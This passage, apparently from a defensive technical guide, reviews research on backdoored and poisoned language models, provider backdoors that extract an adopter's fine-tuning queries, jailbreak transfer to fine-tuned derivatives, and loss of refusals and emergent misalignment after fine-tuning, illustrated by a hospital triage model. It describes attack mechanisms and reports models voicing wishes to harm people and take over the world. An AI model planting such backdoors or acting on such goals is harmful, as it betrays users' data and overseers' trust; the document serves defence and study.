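TrojAI was the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, which it called trojans. It began in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) and tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. Reese and colleagues' final report, published in January 2026, identifies two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast, but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more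 successful, but needs much more computing power.

Clean fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it, which could make the backdoor harder to detect while it is still dangerous. In one of the programme's rounds on language models, the best detectors from four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection.

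The programme also found "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that clean models acquire by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. These caused false alarms, because an attacker can sometimes exploit a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger. Either fault would be worth fixing for the hospital, but only a planted trigger would be evidence of tampering.

Detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on, and methods that worked for images needed substantial changes to work for text. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee the complete removal of a backdoor. They list language models with more than seven billion weights as an area for future research, so the results offer little assurance about the largest open-weight models.

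### What the undetectability proof covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, so even a better scanner could not detect every backdoor.

The broader result applies to any classifier that a defender can query but not inspect. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if it does. Anyone with the secret key can sign inputs, but if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. A bank that bought access to a loan classifier could therefore test it for years without discovering that certain customers knew how to change its decision by adjusting the last digits of their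 applications. The proof does not show that the extra component would stay hidden from someone who has the model's files.

The narrower result holds even when the defender can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen units. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the tampered model from a clean one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for deep networks or for the language models that adopters download.

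*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender can reconstruct the rule for a backdoor's trigger if the model learned it only from the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. But the defender must first obtain those examples, and the result does not provide a way to discover that a backdoor exists.

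### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. In a hypothetical hub of 100,000 models, 1 in 10,000 has a backdoor, so 10 models are affected. A scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 9 of those 10, along with about 1,000 clean models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
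|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | About 1,000 | About 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of the about 1,009 models flagged by the scan, or 0.9%, have a backdoor. A model that passes has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of having one, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan.

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends heavily on how common backdoors are. If 1 in 100 models from unknown accounts had a backdoor, about 48% of the flags on those models would be correct. Nobody knows the real rate for backdoors in weights, so an adopter cannot calculate this chance for a particular model.

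A second scanner with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags in the original example to about 45%, but only if the two scanners made unrelated mistakes, and a natural trojan could mislead both. Running the same scanner again may not help much. When Bulut gave the reviewing model a different description of the intended changes, it again flagged five of the seven clean models it had wrongly flagged before.

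It is better to investigate what caused the alarm. If the scanner produces a candidate trigger, the adopter can add it to many ordinary inputs and see whether it causes harmful behaviour. A trigger that reliably moves emergency letters to the bottom of the queue is enough reason to reject the model, whether or not anyone planted it.

### What a clean scan means, and when to repeat it

After a clean scan, the hospital can report that a particular version of the scanner, with recorded settings, found no working trigger in files with a particular fingerprint. It can also report the scanner's detection rate for the kinds of backdoor its makers tested. A clean scan does not prove that the model has no backdoor, and the result does not apply to a different version or a compressed copy of the model.

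The hospital should scan the source model before fine-tuning, when any backdoor is likely to be strongest. It should scan again afterwards if outsiders could have added to its training data, if it used unreviewed code, or if it does not fully trust the model's supplier. Merging in another adapter or compressing the fine-tuned model is also a reason to repeat the scan.

In the second round, the hospital should search for triggers and also compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, on both general questions and referral letters, because behaviour that fine-tuning switches on may not need a special phrase. It should store the scanner's outputs as securely as its patient records, because a scan that extracts memorised text may now reproduce the hospital's own letters.

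## Leaks of fine-tuning data and weaknesses shared with the source model

An outsider may know the hospital's source model better than the hospital does. The provider trained it, and anyone can download an open-weight model and study it for months. An outsider might use that knowledge to recover the referral letters the hospital used for fine-tuning, or to find inputs that make the finished model misbehave.

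### What a fine-tuned model leaks without an attack

Models memorise some of their training data even when nobody has tampered with them. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning made models leak more personal data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on artificial records increased leaks, but fine-tuning on a small set of real pathology records reduced them, because the model saw each new name too few times to memorise it. With real data, leaks of names could rise while leaks of postcodes fell. The usual test, which gives the model the true beginning of a record and checks how it continues, underestimated memorisation in most cases.

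### How a provider could steal an adopter's data

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can make these leaks much worse. Before release, the provider trains the model to answer a secret instruction by repeating a query (a user's message) from its training data. At first the model can repeat only the provider's queries, but after an adopter fine-tunes it, the same instruction makes it repeat the adopter's queries. The provider needs only ordinary access to the finished product to extract them.

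The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples from a general dataset and, separately, on 5,000 from a finance dataset. The backdoor did not noticeably lower the models' scores on general tests, so an adopter would have had no warning.

The secret instruction includes the first word of the query the attacker wants. In realistic conditions, the attacker guessed likely first words from public datasets and recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% for the largest model in ideal conditions, where the attacker knew every first word and how many queries began with it.

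These are the best results, and they required many requests. The realistic attack drew 2,000 outputs for each of 50 first words, or 100,000 in total. The ideal one drew up to 200 outputs for each query in the dataset, or up to a million in total. With only 15,000 outputs from a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the queries, compared with 5.0% from a model without the backdoor. The outputs also included invented queries, which the attacker would have to separate from the real ones. Limiting how many requests each user can make would probably slow the attack, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

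### Why training on queries makes the theft possible

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which adds up how unlikely the model considered each token of the training text:

loss = −Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

If the training loss includes the query's tokens, the model learns to write queries as well as responses. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to predict a one-token urgency label from a 400-token referral letter. If the loss includes every token, 400 of its 401 terms train the model to reproduce the letter. If the hospital excludes the letter from the loss, only the label's term remains. The model still receives the letter as input, so the hospital gives up little by excluding it from the loss.

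Zhang and colleagues used version 0.15.1 of TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, which computed the loss on every token by default. By version 0.20, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described a default loss on the response alone for examples that store the prompt and the response in separate fields. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the guide to version 1.12, describes the same default. For examples stored as a list of chat messages, the adopter has to turn on a setting called "assistant_only_loss" to limit the loss to the responses. If each example is a single block of text, the loss covers the whole block.

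The hospital can check this before training by confirming that every token of the letter in a prepared example has the label −100, which TRL gives to every token it leaves out of the loss.

Excluding queries worked well against this attack, cutting the average match ratio from 29.8% to 5.2%. A model without a backdoor, fine-tuned with queries included, scored 13.4%. Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratio by comparing each output with the real query that shares the longest opening with it. If both are 20 tokens long and share only the first 10, the ratio is 2 × 10 / 40, or 50%.

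Excluding instructions from the loss does not fully prevent leaks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a different, poisoning-based attack and also found that this exclusion reduced near-verbatim leaks. But the poisoned models still revealed more of the instructions' wording and meaning than unpoisoned ones in all four combinations of model and dataset. The responses also remain in the loss, so a model that the hospital trained to summarise letters could still memorise patient details from the summaries.

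### Other defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues tested several other measures, most of which had little effect.

| Measure | Model | Match ratio without it | Match ratio with it | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding queries from the loss | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 29.8% | 5.2% | Responses still exposed |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Same | 29.8% | 30.6% | No protection |
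| Compressing the finished model to 8 bits | Same | 29.8% | 30.2% | No protection |
| Adding 1,000 safety examples | Same | 29.8% | 33.9% | No protection |
| Differential privacy, strict (ε = 4) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 50.9% | 0.9% | Mathematics accuracy fell from 14.0% to 1.2% |
| Differential privacy, loose (ε = 100) | Same | 50.9% | 1.3% | Mathematics accuracy fell from 14.0% to 4.6% |

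Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, stopped the theft but ruined the model. It also increased training time and memory use by about half.

Fine-tuning the backdoored model for longer made the leak worse. In one run, the match ratio rose from 10.5% after one pass through the data to 62.9% after ten. Adopters should therefore stop training as soon as accuracy on held-out data levels off.

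An adopter can also ask the model to repeat its training queries and check how many it gets right. This worked when the secret instruction was in plain language. A similarly worded request recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from a clean model. When the secret instruction was nonsense, the same request recovered only 6.2%, too close to the clean model's figure to raise suspicion.

A milder option is to leave randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. According to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, this reduces word-for-word memorisation but gives no formal guarantee.

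### Earlier privacy backdoors

Two years earlier, Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that an attacker can make a model store training examples in its weights. The attacker sets up a unit as a "data trap" that reacts to very few inputs. As in the two-feature classifier, a training step changes the unit's weights by a multiple of the input. It changes the unit's bias, a constant added to its score, by the same multiple. If the weights change by (−1, −3.5) and the bias by −5, dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives the input, (0.2, 0.7). The trap then normally switches itself off, so later training does not overwrite the stored example.

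Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from an image model and from BERT, but they needed the fine-tuned weights. They tested only full fine-tuning for classification. When they could only query the model, they recovered inputs only from small, simple networks. An adopter that keeps its weights private is therefore much safer from this attack than one that uploads its fine-tuned model to a hub.

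A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, showed that an attacker who alters a source model can tell more reliably whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. If a hospital fine-tuned the model on patient records, that alone could reveal that someone had been a patient. The paper recommends that providers publish fingerprints of their files, though these don't help if the provider is the attacker.

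Feng and Tramèr's work also weakens the case for using differential privacy with a large ε. Apart from a small allowance, one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8. Developers have accepted large values because they assumed real attackers would fall far short of this limit. Feng and Tramèr built backdoored models that let an attacker come close to it. So although ε = 100 stopped the theft of queries in the table above, it offers almost no guarantee against other attacks by an untrusted provider.

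### Why an attack on the source model can work on its derivatives

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model produce a wrong output. ODNI's 2022 paper shows a picture of a panda that a model labelled a gibbon with high confidence after small changes to the image.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises each pixel value by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. The score rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, enough to take the predicted probability from below 1% to above 99%.

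If an adopter fine-tunes this classifier and 10% of the weights change sign, the same altered picture still raises the new score by 8, even though the attacker has never seen the new weights. In an unrelated classifier with random signs, the effects of the changes to the picture would mostly cancel out. But real models trained separately often learn similar patterns, and according to ODNI's paper, adversarial examples often work even on models with different designs.

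### How much of this weakness language models inherit

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether inputs that defeat a source model's safeguards also work on models fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned each of eight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. Before any attack, the source models and the fine-tuned models refused nearly all harmful test requests. The simulated attacker had a copy of the source model but could not query the fine-tuned models.

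The researchers counted a transfer as successful if an input defeated both the source model and the derivative. Their method's average success rate ranged from 62.6% for derivatives of Llama 2 13B to 89.0% for derivatives of DeepSeek 7B. An established method gave only 9.4–39.6%, so the rate depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

Inputs usually worked best on derivatives of the model the attacker used to make them. Those made with Llama 2 13B succeeded 62.6% of the time on derivatives of that model, but only about 37% of the time on derivatives of other models. However, inputs made with Qwen 7B worked better on a DeepSeek derivative than on a Qwen one. Many other mismatched pairs had success rates above 60%, so an attacker who guesses the wrong source model may still succeed.

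Using LoRA did not help, with success rates of 66–85% on one of the datasets. Two 70-billion-weight models, which the researchers fine-tuned only with LoRA, had rates of 52–64%.

Tan and colleagues also tested six existing defences and one of their own.

| Source model | No defence | Best existing defence | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 69.6% | 54.6% | 18.2% |
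| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 75.8% | 60.6% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion weights | 89.0% | 66.8% | 31.2% |
| Gemma, 7 billion weights | 67.2% | 47.4% | 23.4% |

In the proposed defence, the adopter secretly reorders the model's internal units and rescales some of its weights before fine-tuning. Matching changes elsewhere keep the model's answers the same, much as doubling one number and halving another leaves their product unchanged. Tan and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in performance on ordinary tasks. They acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected weights could approximate the secret changes.

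It is unclear why this defence works so well. The altered model gives the same answer as the original to every input, including hostile ones, so any protection must come from a difference in the later fine-tuning. Reordering the units should not by itself cause such a difference, since standard training methods treat units the same in any order. An adopter should test the defence on its own model before relying on it. It should also compare the weights with a trusted copy before applying the defence, because reordering can hide a backdoor from that comparison.

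A more realistic danger for the hospital is a letter worded to get a patient seen sooner. Somebody could use the public source model to search for such wording. Tan and colleagues did not test this kind of task, so their rates do not show how often the attack would succeed.

### What to leave out of the training data

Urgency rarely depends on a patient's name, address or record number, so the hospital can delete these before fine-tuning. It should also remove duplicate copies of letters, because a model is more likely to memorise repeated text.

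Filters alone are not enough to keep personal data out of training sets. Li and colleagues, who demonstrated theft through altered model code, list three cases in which regulators found such data. In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company ScatterLab had used private chats that still contained names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2024, the same regulator found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. In 2026, Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the data had been filtered and reviewed by people. The hospital should therefore delete whole fields it does not need and have staff check a sample of the remaining text, because a rare illness and a small town can together identify a patient without a name.

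The hospital should also exclude the letters from the loss and, as with altered model code, show users only the urgency label. Before turning the same model into a chat assistant for family doctors, it should reconsider what the model was trained on.

### Whether to disclose the source model

Naming the source model helps an attacker choose which model to study, but keeping it secret is weak protection because outsiders can often identify it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) does this using only a model's answers. It takes multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. In one example with 40 questions, a related model agreed with the source on 39 and an unrelated one on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, it detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method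 assumes that nobody is filtering the test questions, and it would not work on a product that returns only three labels.

A dishonest provider can recognise its own model more easily by planting a meaningless question with a fixed answer in it. Zhang and colleagues did this with two source models, which still gave the answer in 99% and 81% of attempts after fine-tuning. Models without the planted pair never gave it. An attacker can also guess the source model, since most new derivatives on Hugging Face come from one family, Qwen.

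Keeping the source model secret also prevents customers and auditors from telling whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product, and some licences require the adopter to name the model. The hospital should tell anyone responsible for checking the system exactly which version it uses. It can leave the version off its public website if the licence allows, but it should plan its defences as if attackers already knew it.

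## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards

Providers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning a sound model for another purpose can undo part of this training, even when the adopter is honest and the data is harmless. This can happen without an attacker, unlike cases where fine-tuning activates behaviour that someone planted in the model.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) described the problem and suggested that a model might forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might work against refusing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

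The researchers fine-tuned most of these versions with LoRA on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. They sent each version 288 harmful requests, and a language model judged the answers. They counted refusals as weaker if harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests answered as asked) rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers seven of the models, with three LoRA runs per model on each dataset.

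| Dataset | Content | Runs with weaker refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

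When asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 began to write a plan after being fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, but it still refused after the same amount of fine-tuning on school mathematics.

Full fine-tuning weakened safeguards more than LoRA did. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34–59% after LoRA on the three instruction datasets, and 54–84% after full fine-tuning on them. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 percentage points apart, and in one case 26 points apart.

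The hospital's data pairs each letter with a one-word label, so it looks more like the exam questions than general instructions. The hospital's model will probably keep most of its refusals, though fine-tuning on school mathematics did weaken one model's safeguards by 23 to 35 points. Losing refusals would matter mainly if the hospital reused the model as a chat assistant.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

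*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations researchers have proposed. Safety training may act mainly on the first words of an answer, it may depend on a small set of weights that the new task also changes, or the new data may resemble the safety data closely enough to override it.

The explanation that fine-tuning changes the first words of a model's answer has the most direct support. A language model continues whatever it has begun, so an answer that opens with an apology usually becomes a refusal, and one that opens with "1." usually becomes a list of instructions. Fine-tuning would therefore only have to change the opening to weaken the safeguards.

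Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the gap between the two kinds of request was 97–113% of its original size in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the gap shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weaker refusals and 87% in the rest. The fine-tuned versions still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence on their internal state just before the answer.

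A probe can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause. The result measured at the request was also less clear for requests from other sources, where versions with weaker refusals kept a median of 84% of the gap.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, forced two fine-tuned Llama models to begin every answer with an apology. Without any further change to the models' weights, compliance with harmful requests fell from 86% to 35% in one and from 60% to 2% in the other. This is useful as an experiment but not as a remedy, since the same opening would spoil answers to harmless requests.

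They also copied the output of the original model's last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's output almost completely determines the next word in any language model.

Fine-tuning may weaken safeguards because safety and the new task compete for the same weights. As in the earlier arithmetic for backdoors, a step of task training raises the error on refusals when the gradients of the two tasks point in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues tested whether leaving out conflicting examples would protect Llama 3.1 during full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful compliance reached 76% with random examples and 53% with those that conflicted least, or 67% when they ranked the examples by another method. Avoiding conflict therefore reduced the damage but came nowhere near preventing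 it, which suggests that conflict is not the whole cause.

Guo and colleagues propose that curvature matters more. If the error on refusals has curvature k in some direction, moving the weights a distance m from the best point in that direction raises the error by about ½km². After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, their estimate of k in part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. The same further movement would then raise the error on refusals by about eleven times as much as before. But they measured this rise after the training that weakened the model, so it may be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

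Hsiung and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation, linking the loss of safeguards to similarity between the safety data and the fine-tuning data. This fits the pattern in the table of datasets, because safety training uses conversations that look more like general instructions than like mathematics problems. However, Cao and colleagues did not measure similarity, and similarity would not easily explain why school mathematics weakened the safeguards of one model out of seven.

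### An audit of public fine-tunes

The researchers in these experiments fine-tuned the models themselves. Han and Takahashi instead tested 20 models that other people had published, comparing them with the instruction-tuned originals of four families. They used 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts and reserved about 40% of the prompts for scoring. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote.

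The table gives the average points lost on a 100-point scale. A negative number means the published models did better than the original.

| Original | Models | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
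| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

The average safety loss of 4.9 points in the first row overstates the effect of fine-tuning. One of the eight models is Meta's raw base model, which never had the original's safety training and scored 17.5 points lower than the original. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Two others probably started from the base model too, as the comparison of weights suggested. Without those two, the average loss is 0.9 points, and one of the remaining five models improved by 6.2 points.

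After fine-tuning, the small Qwen models were no less safe on average, but they refused far more harmless requests. One of them, fine-tuned to use software tools, scored 18.5 points higher on refusing harmful requests and 29.7 points lower on answering harmless ones, so a test of safety alone would have made it look like an improvement.

The audit is better evidence of how much outcomes vary than of their average size. Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand from those with fuller documentation. Their judges agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of the answers, and the researchers call the point differences "directional". Every model also received the same system prompt, which included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and may have hidden some of the damage. One of the eight small Llama models lost only 1.9 points even though its maker had deliberately removed its refusals. The general-ability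 scores are also weak evidence, at least for the smallest models, because the original Llama scored only 16.9 out of 100.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model's answers to questions that weren't about programming then included wishes to harm people and take over the world.

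The purpose implied by the data seems to matter as much as the code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). That paper found that bad data from four unrelated fields strengthened the same small set of internal patterns, which it describes as a persona already present in the model. Suppressing these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on the bad data raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

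The original evidence was fairly thin. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues' best-known result, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of 12 open-weight models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice was more damaging and affected all 12. However, the test questions covered harm and safety, so part of that result is the models giving the kind of answers they had been trained to give.

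Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score was

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

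A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model now always behaves badly. Suppose a model deceives in 60% of answers before fine-tuning and 77% after. The rate rose by 17 points out of a possible 40, so the shift is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion weights | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.236 |
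| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.001 |

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The results may be compatible, because Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion weights. The two newest models were the least affected, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual design in which LoRA left many components unchanged, so another fine-tuning method might affect it more. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

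Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code. The models showed no misalignment on the eight original questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18, so an adopter who tested only with those questions would have missed the increase.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly realigned a misaligned model, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers.

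Fine-tuning a model on ordinary referral letters carries little risk of weakening its safeguards. The risk would be much greater if a hospital trained a model to write wrong medical advice so that students could practise spotting it.

### Subliminal learning

An adopter who is short of data may fine-tune a model on text that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that this can pass on traits that aren't visible in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model that had been made to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on both models starting from the same source model. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can spread in the same way.

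A simple linear model shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the source model has weights w and the model that writes the data has weights w + d, where d includes the unwanted trait. The learner starts at w. When it trains on the writer's answer to an input x, its weights change by

change = η (d · x) x

where η is the step size. Multiplying this change by d measures how far it takes the learner towards the writer. The result is η (d · x)², which can't be negative. With d = (1, 2), x = (1, 1) and a step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.3, including one that the adopter had no intention of changing. A learner that started from different weights has no such guarantee, because the gap between it and the writer is no longer d. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for a small training step in neural networks.

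Filtering the text for bad content offers little protection, because the trait may not appear in it. If the hospital wants synthetic letters to supplement its archive, it should generate them with the provider's unmodified model or with a model from an unrelated family. The riskiest choice is another model fine-tuned from the same source model as its own.

### Models stripped of safeguards on purpose

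Some publishers remove safeguards deliberately. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models on the hub had tags indicating this, such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but removing refusals alone does not break that rule. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for cyberattacks. Another stripped version from the same account was still available in November.

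An adopter might choose such a model for an innocent reason, such as needing to process letters about overdoses that a standard model refuses. An adopter is more likely to choose one by accident, by picking a fine-tune whose parent or grandparent had its refusals removed. The adopter should therefore check every ancestor in the lineage record for these tags.

### Testing before and after fine-tuning

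The audit's results suggest measuring harmful compliance, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and general ability. The adopter should run the same tests on the source model and the finished one, using the chat template, system prompt and compression planned for deployment. Because random seeds can make such a difference, the adopter must test the exact model it will deploy, not another model trained the same way.

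Small tests can miss real damage to a model's safeguards. The table shows roughly how many harmful requests to test each model with for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5%, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Harmful compliance after fine-tuning | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50 |
| 15% | 140 |
| 10% | 430 |

Domingues and colleagues used about 400 questions for each behaviour and discarded any result based on fewer than 100. For the hospital, 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones that sound dangerous would be a reasonable start. The harmless set should include real letters about overdoses, abuse and stab wounds, because a model that refuses to label those would delay care for some of the most urgent patients.

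General ability needs its own test because a model that has lost some of it can look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues treat a rise in bad behaviour as doubtful evidence of misalignment if general ability has also dropped by more than five points. They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, to separate the effect of bad answers from that of fine-tuning itself. Most adopters could skip the control models unless they find a problem and need to know its cause.

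A language model can do most of the judging, but staff should read a sample of the answers because an adopter can't assume that its own judge is reliable. The two judges that Cao and colleagues used agreed on 98.7% of the answers from LoRA versions, but the three judges in the audit agreed far less often.

An adopter with the weights can also use the probe from Cao and colleagues' study, which needs only one pass through the model per request and no generated answers. Within one family of fine-tunes, it ranked the models well by how much their refusals had weakened. It can help an adopter choose which saved versions to test fully, but it does not give a compliance rate. The probe at the end of the request still detected harmful requests after fine-tuning, so an adopter could keep it running as a filter.

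### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to change the weights less. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Model and method | Harmful compliance at first | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | Knowledge test, before and after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, full | 6% | 75% | 71% | 69% to 28% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6% | 2% | 45% | 69% to 65% |
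| Qwen2.5, full | 7% | 64% | 58% | 74% to 51% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7% | 5% | 9% | 74% to 72% |

LoRA protected both models well at first, but Llama had lost much of that protection after 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning reduced Llama's knowledge score almost to the level of random guessing on four-option questions. The training recipe was evidently harsh, and an adopter who trained more gently might see smaller losses.

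Stopping fine-tuning early also limits misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of seven cases, an earlier saved version had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. With reckless medical advice, no such version existed. Hosted services may not let adopters save intermediate versions, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance, though they tried only one setting.

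Adopters can also add safety examples, and the timing appears to matter. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 extra refusals before fine-tuning it, which reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised compliance to 60%. Safety training after fine-tuning worked far better. Ten safety examples fully restored refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Li and colleagues similarly found that defences applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

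Mixing refusals into the task data should help for the same reason, since the model would keep training on them while it learned the task, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. They also did not measure over-refusal after the repair. The models mostly kept their general ability, although one lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

A patch applied afterwards needs no training by the adopter. Han and Takahashi's patch starts from the difference between the original model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This gives a direction v of length 1, and the patch changes a table of weights W to

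W + λ v (vᵀW)

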